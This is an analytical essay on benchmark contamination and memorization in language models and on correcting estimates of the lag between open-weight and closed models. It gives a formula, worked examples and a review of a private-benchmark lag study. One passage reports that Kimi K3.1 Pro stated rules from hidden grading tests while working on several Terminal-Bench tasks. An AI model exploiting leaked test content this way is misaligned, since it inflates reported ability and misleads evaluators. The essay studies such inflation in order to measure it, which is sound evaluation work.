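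The figures for Phi-3 fit this explanation. In the first version it dropped by almost 10 points and solved a little over 68% of GSM1k. In the published version, which is the one to use, every Phi-3 model solved at least 74% and none dropped by more than 4.4 points. The researchers also cut the new set from 1,250 problems to 1,205 between versions, which may have had some effect, but removing 45 problems could not by itself account for a change this large.

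### What the link with memorization shows

To find out whether the drops came from contamination, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8k's test questions. Language models predict text one token at a time, and they usually give higher probabilities to text they saw in training. For a question of *c* characters made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ)

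Dividing by the number of characters allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. Models that assigned GSM8k higher probability also tended to lose more accuracy on the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives this as r² = 0.36, but its main text calls it a rank correlation, and the p-value fits an unsquared correlation of 0.36 over roughly three dozen models. The square of 0.36 is 0.13, so the probabilities account for only about an eighth of the variation in the ranking of drops.

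This is moderate evidence that some models were trained on GSM8k, but it can't show how much of any model's drop comes from that. A model trained on a lot of mathematics might also assign a higher probability to arithmetic problems that weren't in its training data. Comparing the probability of GSM8k's text with that of GSM1k's would have been a cleaner test, because no model had been trained on GSM1k.

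The exceptions also suggest that contamination and overfitting don't always occur together. The Llemma models (open mathematics models whose training data is public) assigned GSM8k a high probability, and their developers found a few of its questions in the data, but their scores hardly dropped on the new questions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which another team built from a Mistral model, dropped by 7.2 points although it assigned GSM8k a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward signal used in its training passed on correct chains of reasoning for GSM8k without the questions themselves. Other developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of a model that did best on the benchmark.

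The measure also requires the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone who has downloaded a model can calculate these probabilities, but closed developers' interfaces generally don't return them. Outsiders can therefore check open-weight models for memorization much more thoroughly, and a lack of such findings about closed models is weak evidence that they are uncontaminated.

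### Qwen2.5 and the MATH benchmark

The GSM1k study tested no Qwen models, although Alibaba's Qwen family has since become one of the most important open-weight families. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of Qwen2.5 for memorization without writing a matching set of questions. They cut off each benchmark question partway through and asked the model to continue. A model that had never seen the question could sometimes guess the ending but should rarely reproduce a long ending word for word.

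The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the last 40% of the question after reading the first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

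MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, a public benchmark of competition problems. AMC and AIME are American school competitions. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before the last two tests in the table existed, and it completed none of their questions. That pattern is hard to explain without contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of the text, against 2.4% for Llama. The low figures for MinervaMath, an older public set, suggest that publishing a benchmark does not by itself lead a model to memorize it.

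Wu and colleagues then tested whether memorized answers could be mistaken for learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for correct answers, but in one version they gave rewards at random. Random rewards still raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, but not Llama's. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought little or no reliable improvement, while correct rewards brought steady gains. The researchers conclude that the training mostly taught Qwen the answer format and helped it retrieve solutions it had already stored. Earlier researchers had proposed instead that random rewards draw out useful habits such as reasoning in code, and this one experiment probably doesn't rule that out for every case.

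These results don't measure how many points of Qwen's score are inflation, because a model may have memorized questions it could have solved anyway. Although Qwen2.5 was contaminated, it also seems to be better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 on clean problems. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5 did better at multi-step arithmetic than the best of its 16 attempts before training, while Llama did not improve on its own best of 16. Wu and colleagues also tested no closed models, so their results can't show the difference in inflation between open and closed models.

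### gpt-oss-120b and the trouble with ranks

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first large open-weight model in years. In one check that month, it fell from 9th place to 24th on LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions. This looks like overfitting to older tests, though a fall in rank is much weaker evidence than a drop in score between matched question sets. Rank depends on which other models are included and how close their scores are, and the tests may cover different skills. Overfitting would be interesting here because OpenAI's closed models had shown no sign of it on GSM1k.

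Rankings from the testing company Vals AI show how differences in skill can look like overfitting. Vals AI's *GPT OSS 120B* ranks the model 13th of 88 on AIME, 21st of 98 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and 35th of 37 on a test of legal cases. The simpler explanation is that gpt-oss-120b is good at mathematics and programming and knows less about other subjects. If it were overfitted to public tests in general, it would probably have ranked higher than 55th of 89 on MMLU Pro, a well-known public test of general knowledge. The lists aren't equivalent, since the shorter ones probably contain mostly recent, stronger models.

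An open-weight model's score can also depend on its host, because companies that offer the model as a service set it up differently. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME 32 times with each of several hosts and got surprisingly different scores. If two benchmarks use different hosts, some of the drop in a model's score from one to the other may come from the hosting. Closed models have this problem less often because their developers control how they run.

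Even if gpt-oss-120b was overfitted, correcting its score would not have changed the lag. When the model came out, Artificial Analysis placed it below the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 on its index, in a note that Willison reproduced, so even an inflated score did not set the open frontier there.

### Openness, size or developer

GSM1k tested enough models to partly separate these explanations. Openness alone does not explain the drops well. Cohere's closed Command had the third-largest drop of all 63 models, and Mistral Medium, also closed, dropped by 3.5 points, while the open-weight Llama 2 and DBRX models barely dropped.

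Size, or the ability that tends to come with it, explains more of the drop in scores on the new questions. In several families the drop shrinks as the models grow. With the standard prompt, it fell from 8.0 points for the 6-billion-parameter Yi to 3.5 for the 34-billion one, and from about 6 for the 8-billion Llama 3 models to just over 1 for the 70-billion ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral kept the test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. They lean towards thinking that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has also seen the old ones.

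Google's models show a similar pattern. Scores for its small open Gemma models dropped by 2.0 points on average, while scores for its closed Gemini models rose slightly. It seems unlikely that Google filtered its data carefully for one family and carelessly for the other. However, CodeLlama and Llama 2 show no clear trend with size.

Ability can't fully explain the drops either, because models with similar GSM8k scores dropped by very different amounts. Five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 75% and 83% with the standard prompt, and on average they gained 0.9 points on the new questions. Seven open-weight models in the same range dropped by 3.6 points on average, and two closed Mistral models by 2.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped by 0.9 points and Llama 3 8B Instruct by 6.2, though their GSM8k scores were almost the same (76.0% and 75.2%). These scores are an imperfect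 measure of ability, because the scoring program marks correct answers in an unexpected format as wrong. Claude 3 Opus, at 80%, was probably better at school arithmetic than its score suggests. Still, a difference of more than four points is hard to attribute to ability alone, and the results differ more clearly between particular developers than between open and closed models.

Openness does matter indirectly, because anyone can train a model with public weights further on mathematics and enter the result on a leaderboard. Xwin-Math and Math-Shepherd were made this way, and Zhang and colleagues found that many lesser-known models near the top of one popular leaderboard did substantially worse on the new questions. Such models raise the average drop in score for open-weight models, but they are rarely the best open-weight models available.

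Llama 3 70B Instruct, the strongest open-weight model in the study, dropped by only 1.4 points on the new questions, from 91.4% to 90.0%. GPT-4 gained 1.2 points and GPT-4o dropped by 0.2, so the best open model's score was inflated by only one to three points more than those of the best closed models, which is about the size of the noise. The average drop among open models would therefore have been too large a correction for 2024.

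### The models that now set the open frontier

That small difference in 2024 doesn't show that today's leading open models are uncontaminated. When a model can solve over 90% of new school problems, memorizing the old ones adds little to its score, so a replication can't detect much inflation. Scores on harder benchmarks can be inflated more. A model that can work out 60% of a test's questions and has memorized half of the rest would score 80%, and only a fresh set of questions would reveal the 20 points of inflation.

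The same ceiling hides overfitting in closed models, since GPT, Claude and Gemini may have been trained on GSM8k questions but could score well without that exposure. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study that changed the numbers in problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, and they report that its results suggest substantial contamination even in frontier models. If that is right, we can't assume from closed models' clean record on GSM8k that they aren't overfitted to harder tests.

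Researchers have also turned GSM8k questions into templates, changing the names and numbers each time. Templates take little effort to use and can produce as many new versions as a tester needs, but they are a narrower test than GSM1k. A model that learned how to solve one particular problem, rather than its final answer, may do well on every version. A model may also do worse because the new numbers are harder to calculate with, which reflects its arithmetic more than its memory.

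Neither the GSM1k study nor that of Wu and colleagues includes Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM, which have led the open frontier at various points in 2026. The only evidence on DeepSeek comes from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a small, specialised model from early 2024, so it is a weak guide to DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the standard prompt, the model solved only about 20% of either GSM set, probably because the scoring program could not read its answers. With the other prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8k and 69.6% on GSM1k, a drop of 6.4 points and the second largest with that prompt. The evidence on Qwen is more recent. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3 shows memorization similar to Qwen2.5's, and a version of Qwen3 had the best open-weight score in Epoch's table for part of 2025. Contamination in a frontier family is therefore quite likely, but these results don't show how many points it added.

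Yearly competitions are a free source of new questions, but they are small. Suppose an open and a closed model each solve about 70% of the questions, and a tester compares how far their scores drop from an old set to a new one. If the models' mistakes were independent, the standard error of the difference between the drops would be about 17 points with 30 questions in each set, as in the AIME, and about 2.6 points with 1,205, as in GSM1k. In practice models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the error would be somewhat smaller. Even so, one year's AIME could not detect that the open model's score was inflated by five points more than the closed model's, which could add months to the lag. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro also include recent competition problems.

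GSM1k is no longer very useful for testing new models. To test closed models, the researchers had to send its questions to the developers' interfaces, and they promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. They held back a few extra problems in case the set leaked, but any model developed after the questions are published may have been trained on them too. Repeating the test on current frontier models would require new questions matched to a harder benchmark, probably more than a thousand of them.

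## Converting an inflated score into months of lag

A fresh-set replication measures inflation in points, but defenders and governments plan in months. To convert points into months, we need to know how fast closed models improve. If the closed frontier gains two points a month, an open-weight model whose score is four points too high will look two months closer to the frontier than it is.

### The correction

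Suppose the closed frontier's real score rises by *r* points a month. An open-weight model with a real score of T and inflation of I_open has a published score of T + I_open. Closed models' published scores are inflated by I_closed points.

The measured lag goes back to the date when the published closed frontier reached T + I_open. On that date the real closed frontier stood at T + I_open − I_closed. If open-weight models are the more inflated ones, this is higher than T, so closed models had reached T some time before. At *r* points a month, that was (I_open − I_closed) / *r* months earlier. Therefore

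corrected lag = measured lag + (I_open − I_closed) / r

If closed models' scores are the more inflated ones, the last term is negative and the lag gets shorter.

The scores and release dates of successive closed leaders give both the measured lag and the rate. Testing an open and a closed model on both the old test and a fresh one gives the inflation. The open model's drop minus the closed model's drop equals I_open − I_closed if any extra difficulty in the fresh questions lowers both scores by the same number of points.

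The test for inflation should use the closed model that the open model has just matched. Today's leading closed model is a fair substitute only if inflation in closed models' scores has stayed about the same since the matched model's release.

Here is an invented example in which the closed frontier gains 2 points a month.

| | Old test | Fresh test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 70 | 62 | 8 |
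| Best closed model | 80 | 79 | 1 |

The open model is 10 points behind on the old test, which is a lag of 5 months at 2 points a month. Its score drops 7 points more than the closed model's on the fresh test, which adds 3.5 months and brings the corrected lag to 8.5 months. Dividing the fresh test's 17-point gap by 2 gives the same answer.

If the fresh questions had been 4 points harder for both models, the open model would have scored 58 and the closed one 75. Their scores would have dropped by 12 and 5 points, and the difference between the drops would still be 7. Someone who tested only the open model would have attributed all 12 points to inflation and estimated a lag of 11 months.

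Testers need the formula when they have fresh scores for only a few models, which is the more common case. If they can run a whole series of older closed models on the fresh questions, they can instead find the first one that scored at least 62 and count the months since its release.

### The correction in ECI points

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to 1 September 2026. All 13 models that set records in that period were closed. A separate Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found that progress sped up in April 2024 and estimated a rate of 15.5 points a year after that. Each ECI point by which open models' scores are inflated more than closed models' therefore makes the lag look about 0.8 months shorter (0.86 at the first rate and 0.78 at the second).

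*How far behind are open models* finds that the lag differs by about four months between its public and private benchmarks. If overfitting explained all of that difference, it would have to inflate open models' scores by about 5 points more than closed models' scores. This estimate is based on the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), which OpenAI released four months apart.

An ECI point is a unit on Epoch's index, not a percentage point on a benchmark. If an open-weight model scores 7 percentage points lower on fresh questions for one test, that doesn't mean its ECI score is inflated by 7 points, because the index combines many benchmarks and the others may be uncontaminated. To convert properly, one would replace the inflated scores with fresh ones and fit the index again.

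Epoch's lag estimates for early 2026 offer a check on the rate. At 14 to 15.5 points a year, the average score gap of 8 points corresponds to 6.2 to 6.9 months. This agrees well with Epoch's six-month lag, which required an open model to score higher than the closed one, but not with its four-month lag, which includes an allowance for uncertainty. So the rate seems sound, and the six-month figure is the better one to correct. If open models' scores were inflated by five points more than closed models' scores, the lag would rise to about ten months.

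The rate should also come from the period being measured. Before April 2024 the frontier gained only 8.3 points a year, so the same 5 points of inflation would have hidden about seven months of lag.

### Near the top of a benchmark

A percentage score can't exceed 100, so closed models' top scores must rise more slowly as they approach that limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to closed models' best GPQA Diamond scores against the computing power used to train them. A more flexible curve gives largely the same result.

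Item response theory predicts a similar shape. If the frontier's ability rises by 0.08 units a month, its score rises fastest at 50% and much more slowly near the top:

| Frontier's score | Gain per month | Lag hidden by one point of differential inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 0.5 months |
| 80% | 1.3 points | 0.8 months |
| 90% | 0.7 points | 1.4 months |
| 95% | 0.4 points | 2.6 months |

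Applying the points-per-month rate at 50% to a model that scores 95% would therefore make the hidden lag about five times too short. Chance error, measured in months, is also larger at high scores. If each set has 1,200 questions and the models' mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models' drops is about 2.9 points at 50% and 1.3 points at 95%, which convert to 1.4 and 3.3 months.

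One remedy is to convert every score to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before applying the formula. In the invented example, the closed frontier rose from 70% to 80% in five months, or 0.108 units of log odds a month. The open model's score dropped by 0.358 units and the closed model's by 0.061. The difference equals 2.75 months of progress at that rate, so the corrected lag is about 7.7 months instead of 8.5. Even in the middle of the scale, using log odds instead of percentages can change the estimate by most of a month.

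ECI has no maximum score, and Epoch AI describes its frontier as advancing linearly since September 2024, so this problem is smaller there.

### When the frontier moves in jumps

The closed frontier rises in steps, each time a developer releases a better model, but the formula approximates it with a straight line. Between 7 August and 18 November 2025 the best ECI score rose only from GPT-5's 150.0 to GPT-5 Pro's 150.3. Gemini 3 Pro then raised it to 153.1 in a day.

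Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.0 in the same data, just above GPT-5 Pro. A correction of 0.5 points would not change its lag, but one slightly over a point would put it below GPT-5 and add more than three months. The next table subtracts invented amounts of inflation from the real scores of K2.6 and Kimi K3, and assumes that the closed models' scores are not inflated. "By record" counts the months from when a closed model first reached the reduced score to the Kimi model's launch, and "by formula" uses a rate of 14 points a year.

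| Invented inflation | K2.6, by record | K2.6, by formula | K3, by record | K3, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 months | 5.0 months | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 0.5 points | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 points | 8.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 3 points | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 points | 12.1 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |

The formula is never off by more than a month for K3, but it is off by almost three months in the last row for K2.6, mainly because K2.6's measured lag starts from the jump to Gemini 3 Pro. On Epoch's fitted line, the frontier would have reached 151.0 around the end of August 2025, which makes K2.6's uncorrected lag 7.6 months. Adding 4.3 months for 5 points of inflation gives 11.9 months, close to the table's 12.1.

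For a single model, it is therefore better to subtract the inflation and check the record of closed releases for the date when a model first reached the corrected score. The formula works better for an average over many days or models, where the jumps partly even out.

### Inflation measured on other models

Inflation varies by model and benchmark, and most of the available measurements are of models that are not among today's leaders. The largest drop on GSM1k, 8 points, came from a 6-billion-parameter Yi model released in 2023. Llama 3 70B Instruct, the strongest open-weight model in that study, dropped by only 1.4 points, so applying the Yi model's drop to it would have made the correction more than five times too large.

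*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) studies methods for detecting contamination in open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters and warns that behavior "may differ at frontier scale". Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen 3.8 model are many times larger than any model in the study.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats the MaxxBench test on newer models. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, a drop of 15.8 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped by 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%.

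These drops are large, but they can't go into the formula because the comparison includes no closed model. Kimi's differential inflation would be less than one point if a closed model of similar ability also lost 15 points because the changed tasks are harder, but almost 11 points if that model lost 5. The formula also requires the closed frontier's monthly gain on DeepSWE.

It is also risky to apply an inflation figure from one version of a model to the next. In the same paper's test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden grading tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, K3. These counts are rough because an automatic judge made them from one attempt per task, but inflation measured on K3 would probably be too low for K3.1 Pro.

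The paper also looks at base models, which are models before developers train them to follow instructions. It counts as leaked any test question that a model writes out word for word, with its answer, when neither was in the prompt. It then marks all leaked questions as wrong and recomputes each model's average over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Developer | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
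|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

These losses shouldn't be used as inflation, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having memorized them. MiMo's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, falls from 98.8% to 25.8% under this rule, which is probably far below what it would score on new problems. The rule also misses questions that a model has memorized only partly, and any training on similar tasks. Still, the contrast between DeepSeek and ERNIE makes a single correction for "open models" hard to defend. The lag depends on the inflation of whichever model sets the open frontier.

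### A rate that is itself inflated

The formula uses the closed frontier's real rate of gain, but people usually estimate that rate from published scores. The estimate is too high if inflation grows over time, though a constant amount of inflation in every closed model doesn't affect it. Suppose the published closed frontier gains 2 points a month, and half a point of that comes from growing inflation. The real rate is then 1.5 points a month, so one point of differential inflation hides 0.67 months of lag instead of 0.5. Using the published rate therefore makes the corrected lag too short.

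This is plausible because a benchmark's questions spread further across the web the longer it has been public. Testers can check by giving the fresh questions to two or three closed models of different ages and comparing the slope of their scores against release date with the published slope. *Prescriptive Scaling* also proposes a test for inflation that appears after a benchmark's release, based on comparing shifts across benchmarks.

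### How uncertainty carries into the months

Write D for the differential inflation, M for the measured lag and σ for a standard error. If the errors are independent and fairly small, the standard error of the corrected lag is approximately

√( σ_M² + (σ_D / r)² + (D × σ_r / r²)² )

The second term is the error in the inflation estimate, converted into months. The third is the error in the rate, which matters more when the correction is large.

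In the invented example, if each test had 1,205 questions, as GSM1k does, and the models' mistakes were independent, the standard error of the 7-point difference would be about 2.5 points, or 1.3 months. If the rate were 2 points a month with a standard error of 0.3, its uncertainty would contribute another 0.5 months. The combined standard error would be about 1.4 months, so a 90% interval for the corrected lag would run from about 6 to 11 months even if the measured lag of 5 months were exact. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the inflation, which only writing more questions or testing more models would reduce.

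For ECI, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year for the rate since April 2024. At those rates, five points of differential inflation would hide 3.3 to 4.6 months of lag. A 2-point error in the inflation estimate would shift the result by about 1.6 months in either direction, which is more than the 1.3-month spread due to uncertainty in the rate.

The index score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, about 2.5 points either side of its estimate. At 14 points a year, that is about two months of uncertainty in each direction before any correction for overfitting.

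## Measuring the lag on private benchmarks only

Measuring the lag only on benchmarks whose questions developers have never had avoids the need to estimate score inflation and correct for it. The fullest attempt is *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark. Håvard Tveit Ihle, the AI researcher behind WeirdML, announced it on 28 May 2026.

The team used 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, which gave about 110 measurements of the lag. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks, almost twice the 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The public figure is close to Epoch AI's estimates of 4 and 6 months for early 2026, so the two analyses agree where they overlap.

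### Dating each score level

For each benchmark, the team chose a series of score levels, usually every 5 percentage points from 5% upwards. For each level, they found the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it, and counted the months between the two releases. On METR's test, the levels are task lengths in minutes. On ARC-AGI-2, the team spaced the levels more closely because several models scored within a narrow range.

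In an invented example, Closed P scored 52% on a benchmark in January, Closed Q 61% in May and Closed R 66% in August. No open-weight model reached 50% until Open T scored 61% in November.

| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | P, January | T, November | 10 months |
| 55% | Q, May | T, November | 6 months |
| 60% | Q, May | T, November | Same pair as at 55%, so not counted again |
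| 65% | R, August | None yet | Not counted |

If the same two models determine the lag at several levels of one benchmark, the team counts that pair only once. It doesn't count a level until an open model reaches it.

The method requires judgement because no benchmark has tested every important model. A missing open-weight model makes the lag look too long and a missing closed model makes it look too short, so the team rejected a level whenever an untested major model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Suppose the owner of this benchmark never tested Open U, which came out in September and would probably have scored 57%. T was then probably not the first open model to reach 50% or 55%, so the team would reject both levels and keep only the six-month lag at 60%. Keeping the 50% level would have given a lag of ten months when the true lag was eight.

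### What the 8 to 10 months measure

T was six months behind on its release day, because Q had reached 61% in May. But the two lags in the table average eight months, because T also passed a level that P had reached in January. An average lag can therefore be longer than the newest open model's lag behind the closed frontier.

This confused a commenter on the post, who asked how one data point could put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind. The earliest closed model that the commenter listed as ahead of K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2 was Grok 4, released in July 2025, only six and a half months before K2.5. Ihle agreed that K2.5 was less than ten months behind. But it was the first open model to reach a level that closed models had passed about ten months earlier, and the analysis assigns that whole delay to K2.5's release date.

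The average is still useful because, if closed scores rise steadily, it equals the average lag over all days. If a new open leader arrives every G months, each L months behind, closed models reached the scores it newly passes between L and L + G months earlier, and both averages are L + G/2. The 8 to 10 months should therefore be compared with Epoch AI's daily averages, not with the release-day lags of 2 to 3.5 months that yaroslavvb found for recent models. The team's statement that the best open models now perform like the best closed models of 8 to 10 months ago describes a typical day better than the day a strong open model comes out.

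The team dates each lag to the open model's release, which it calls the backward-looking view. Dating it to the closed model's release would be the forward-looking view.

### The 17 benchmarks

The team also checked who had tested the models on each benchmark and whether the scores were comparable. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, wrote that part of the post, and the team lightly edited it. The table gives the conclusions from this check.

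| Benchmark | What it tests | Who ran the tests | Comparable scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private** | | | |
| WeirdML | Machine learning on unusual data | Ihle | Yes |
| SimpleBench | Everyday reasoning | The AI Explained team | Yes |
| METR time horizons | Length of task a model can complete | METR | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | Epoch AI | Mostly, but OpenAI has access to most problems |
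| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | Epoch AI | Mostly, with the same reservation |
| FictionLiveBench | Questions about long stories | fiction.live | Mostly, but the grading method is undocumented |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract puzzles | ARC Prize Foundation | Mostly, but only semi-private |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder abstract puzzles | ARC Prize Foundation | Mostly, but only semi-private |
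| **Public** | | | |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Epoch AI, 16 runs per model | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | Epoch AI, 8 runs per model | Yes |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | Epoch AI, 16 runs per model | Yes |
| Aider Polyglot | Coding in several languages | Its developer, plus submitted results | Mostly, but settings vary |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic questions | The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mostly, but not for open models |
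| GSM8K | School word problems | About 70% developers' own figures | No |
| MMLU | General knowledge | Mostly developers' own figures | No |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | TIGER-Lab, plus submitted results | No |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | Submitted results | No |

Of the eight private benchmarks, only WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's test are both closed to outsiders and consistently run. On four of the other five, developers of closed models had some access to the questions, which could make the lag look longer than it is.

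WeirdML asks a model to write a program that learns from an unfamiliar data set. In one task, the program has to recognise a shape from 512 points, many of them noise. In another, it predicts the winners of beginners' chess games from the moves. According to the project's page, *WeirdML*, a model gets five attempts at each task, and after each of the first four it sees the program's output and its accuracy on the test data. The best of the five is the score for that run. Most models get five runs on each of the 17 tasks, and the final score averages over all of them. Even this benchmark is partly open, because Ihle has published descriptions of six tasks, though he keeps the details of the rest to himself. A developer could therefore practise on similar tasks, but probably has little reason to, since WeirdML is much less well known than GPQA.

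In the public group, the problem is that some scores are self-reported. The team's starting data for Humanity's Last Exam contained almost no Chinese open-weight models, so the team added five by hand from public sources, including developers' own reports. Those five account for every level on that benchmark at which an open model caught up. Developers tend to report scores obtained under favourable settings, which would shorten the measured lag on public benchmarks even if no model had overfitted.

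Test settings can change a model's score by several points. According to Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), a post by an investor in AI companies, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Vals AI measured 80.9%. Moonshot had used its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task, while Vals AI uses the same harness for every model. Closed developers also test their models in their own harnesses, so not all of the 7.4-point difference is an advantage for open models. But a public benchmark that mixes developers' figures with independent ones can easily be wrong by that much for a single model.

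So some of the four-month difference between the private and public lags may come from who ran the tests. A cleaner comparison would be between the three public benchmarks that Epoch AI ran and WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's test. The post gives no separate lag for those six, but the team has published its data and code, so others could calculate it.

The two groups also test different skills. The private group has both ARC tests and WeirdML, while the public group leans towards knowledge, mathematics and coding. In April 2026 Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, wrote that open-weight models are "very far behind" on unusual tests, naming WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. Its author thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but that it would be naive to credit their position to overfitting alone. If open-weight models are weak at unusual problems in general,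 they would score badly on those two tests even if they had never been trained on public benchmark questions.

The team split the benchmarks into four categories to see whether the lag depends more on the skill being tested or on whether the benchmark is private. The lag was clearly longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the split can't separate the two explanations. The team thinks being private probably matters more, but says it has too little data to conclude much about the categories.

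### Judgement calls and missing models

Claude Opus 4.7 did most of this analysis. It wrote nearly all the code, researched the benchmarks, and decided for each level whether the first closed and first open models to reach it in the data would still have been first if the benchmark had tested every relevant model. The team then reviewed these decisions and overruled some, always to accept a level they thought Opus had been too cautious in rejecting. They also spot-checked the final data against the original scores.

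The reasons for each decision are on GitHub, but the post doesn't include the result with only Opus's original choices, so it is hard to tell how much the overrulings changed the result. The overrulings could well have made the private lag longer. When a level is doubtful, it is usually because a model is missing, and independent testers usually run more closed models than open ones. If most of the missing models are open, accepting doubtful levels lengthens the lag.

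The formula L + G/2 shows how much this could matter, with G as the time between the open leaders that a benchmark has tested. If each leader is five months behind on its release day, the average lag is six months when the benchmark tests a new leader every two months, and eight months when it tests one only every six months. Infrequent testing could therefore add two months, about half of the difference between the private and public figures, unless the team caught and rejected the affected levels.

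Some of the private benchmarks do test few open models. Another comment pointed out that METR had not evaluated a Chinese model since the November 2025 version of Kimi K2, which could complete 58-minute tasks half the time, matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a little over eight months earlier. The result fits the lag of 8 to 10 months, but it was already half a year old when the analysis came out. According to the same comment, the latest open model with an official ARC-AGI-2 score was Kimi K2.5, from January 2026.

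The commenter asked whether the team could fill the gap with CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had measured 46% for V4 Pro, 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5, while the official figures for the two closed models were about 69% and 85%. Ihle replied that combining the two sources would not be ideal because the settings differed. This seems right, since CAISI's scores for both closed models were about six points below the official ones. Comparing V4 Pro's 46% with the official closed-model scores would probably overstate its lag.

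The two then worked out that with an official score of 40% or 52%, V4 Pro would have crossed several levels at once. It would have been about five months behind Gemini 3 Pro and other closed models from November 2025 at some levels, and eight to nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro at others. Ihle agreed with these estimates and said he would lean towards accepting at least the highest levels, though it would depend on whether another open model, such as GLM-5.1, might have crossed them first. He had expected V4 to shorten the lag more than it had so far, and thought scores like these could change the results.

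With that mix of lags, V4 Pro's data points on ARC-AGI-2 would average about six or seven months, less than the private estimate. One model on one benchmark wouldn't change that estimate much, but the private benchmarks have few recent data points.

The team's smoothing method adds to this uncertainty. The lag on a given date is an average of the data points around it, weighted toward the closest ones. The latest date has points on only one side, so the estimate for May 2026 relies partly on lags from late 2025. That would make it too low if the lag was growing, or too high if the newest open models had begun to catch up. The team describes its sources as "the best data that we were able to find with medium effort", and its estimate is probably right to within a few months but not much better.

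### The trend since DeepSeek R1

Both curves reach their lowest point around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then rise. Because the two groups share no benchmarks, the team takes the agreement as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. The agreement is weaker support than it might seem, because many of the same models appear in both groups. One unusually good open release would therefore lower both curves at once.

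An earlier result from WeirdML alone fits the upward trend. By the summer of 2025 the team had tested nearly all the major models going back to a GPT-4 version from June 2023, the oldest that could take in enough text for the tasks. The first open model to match that version was Llama 3.1 405B, released more than a year later in July 2024. R1 was the first strong open reasoning model, but neither it nor the improved version from May 2025 caught up with OpenAI's o1 models on WeirdML. By that summer, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly matched DeepSeek without getting further, so 11 months after o1-preview no open model had matched o1's progress. The team concluded that the gap did not seem to be shrinking, but called this tentative because it relied on little data.

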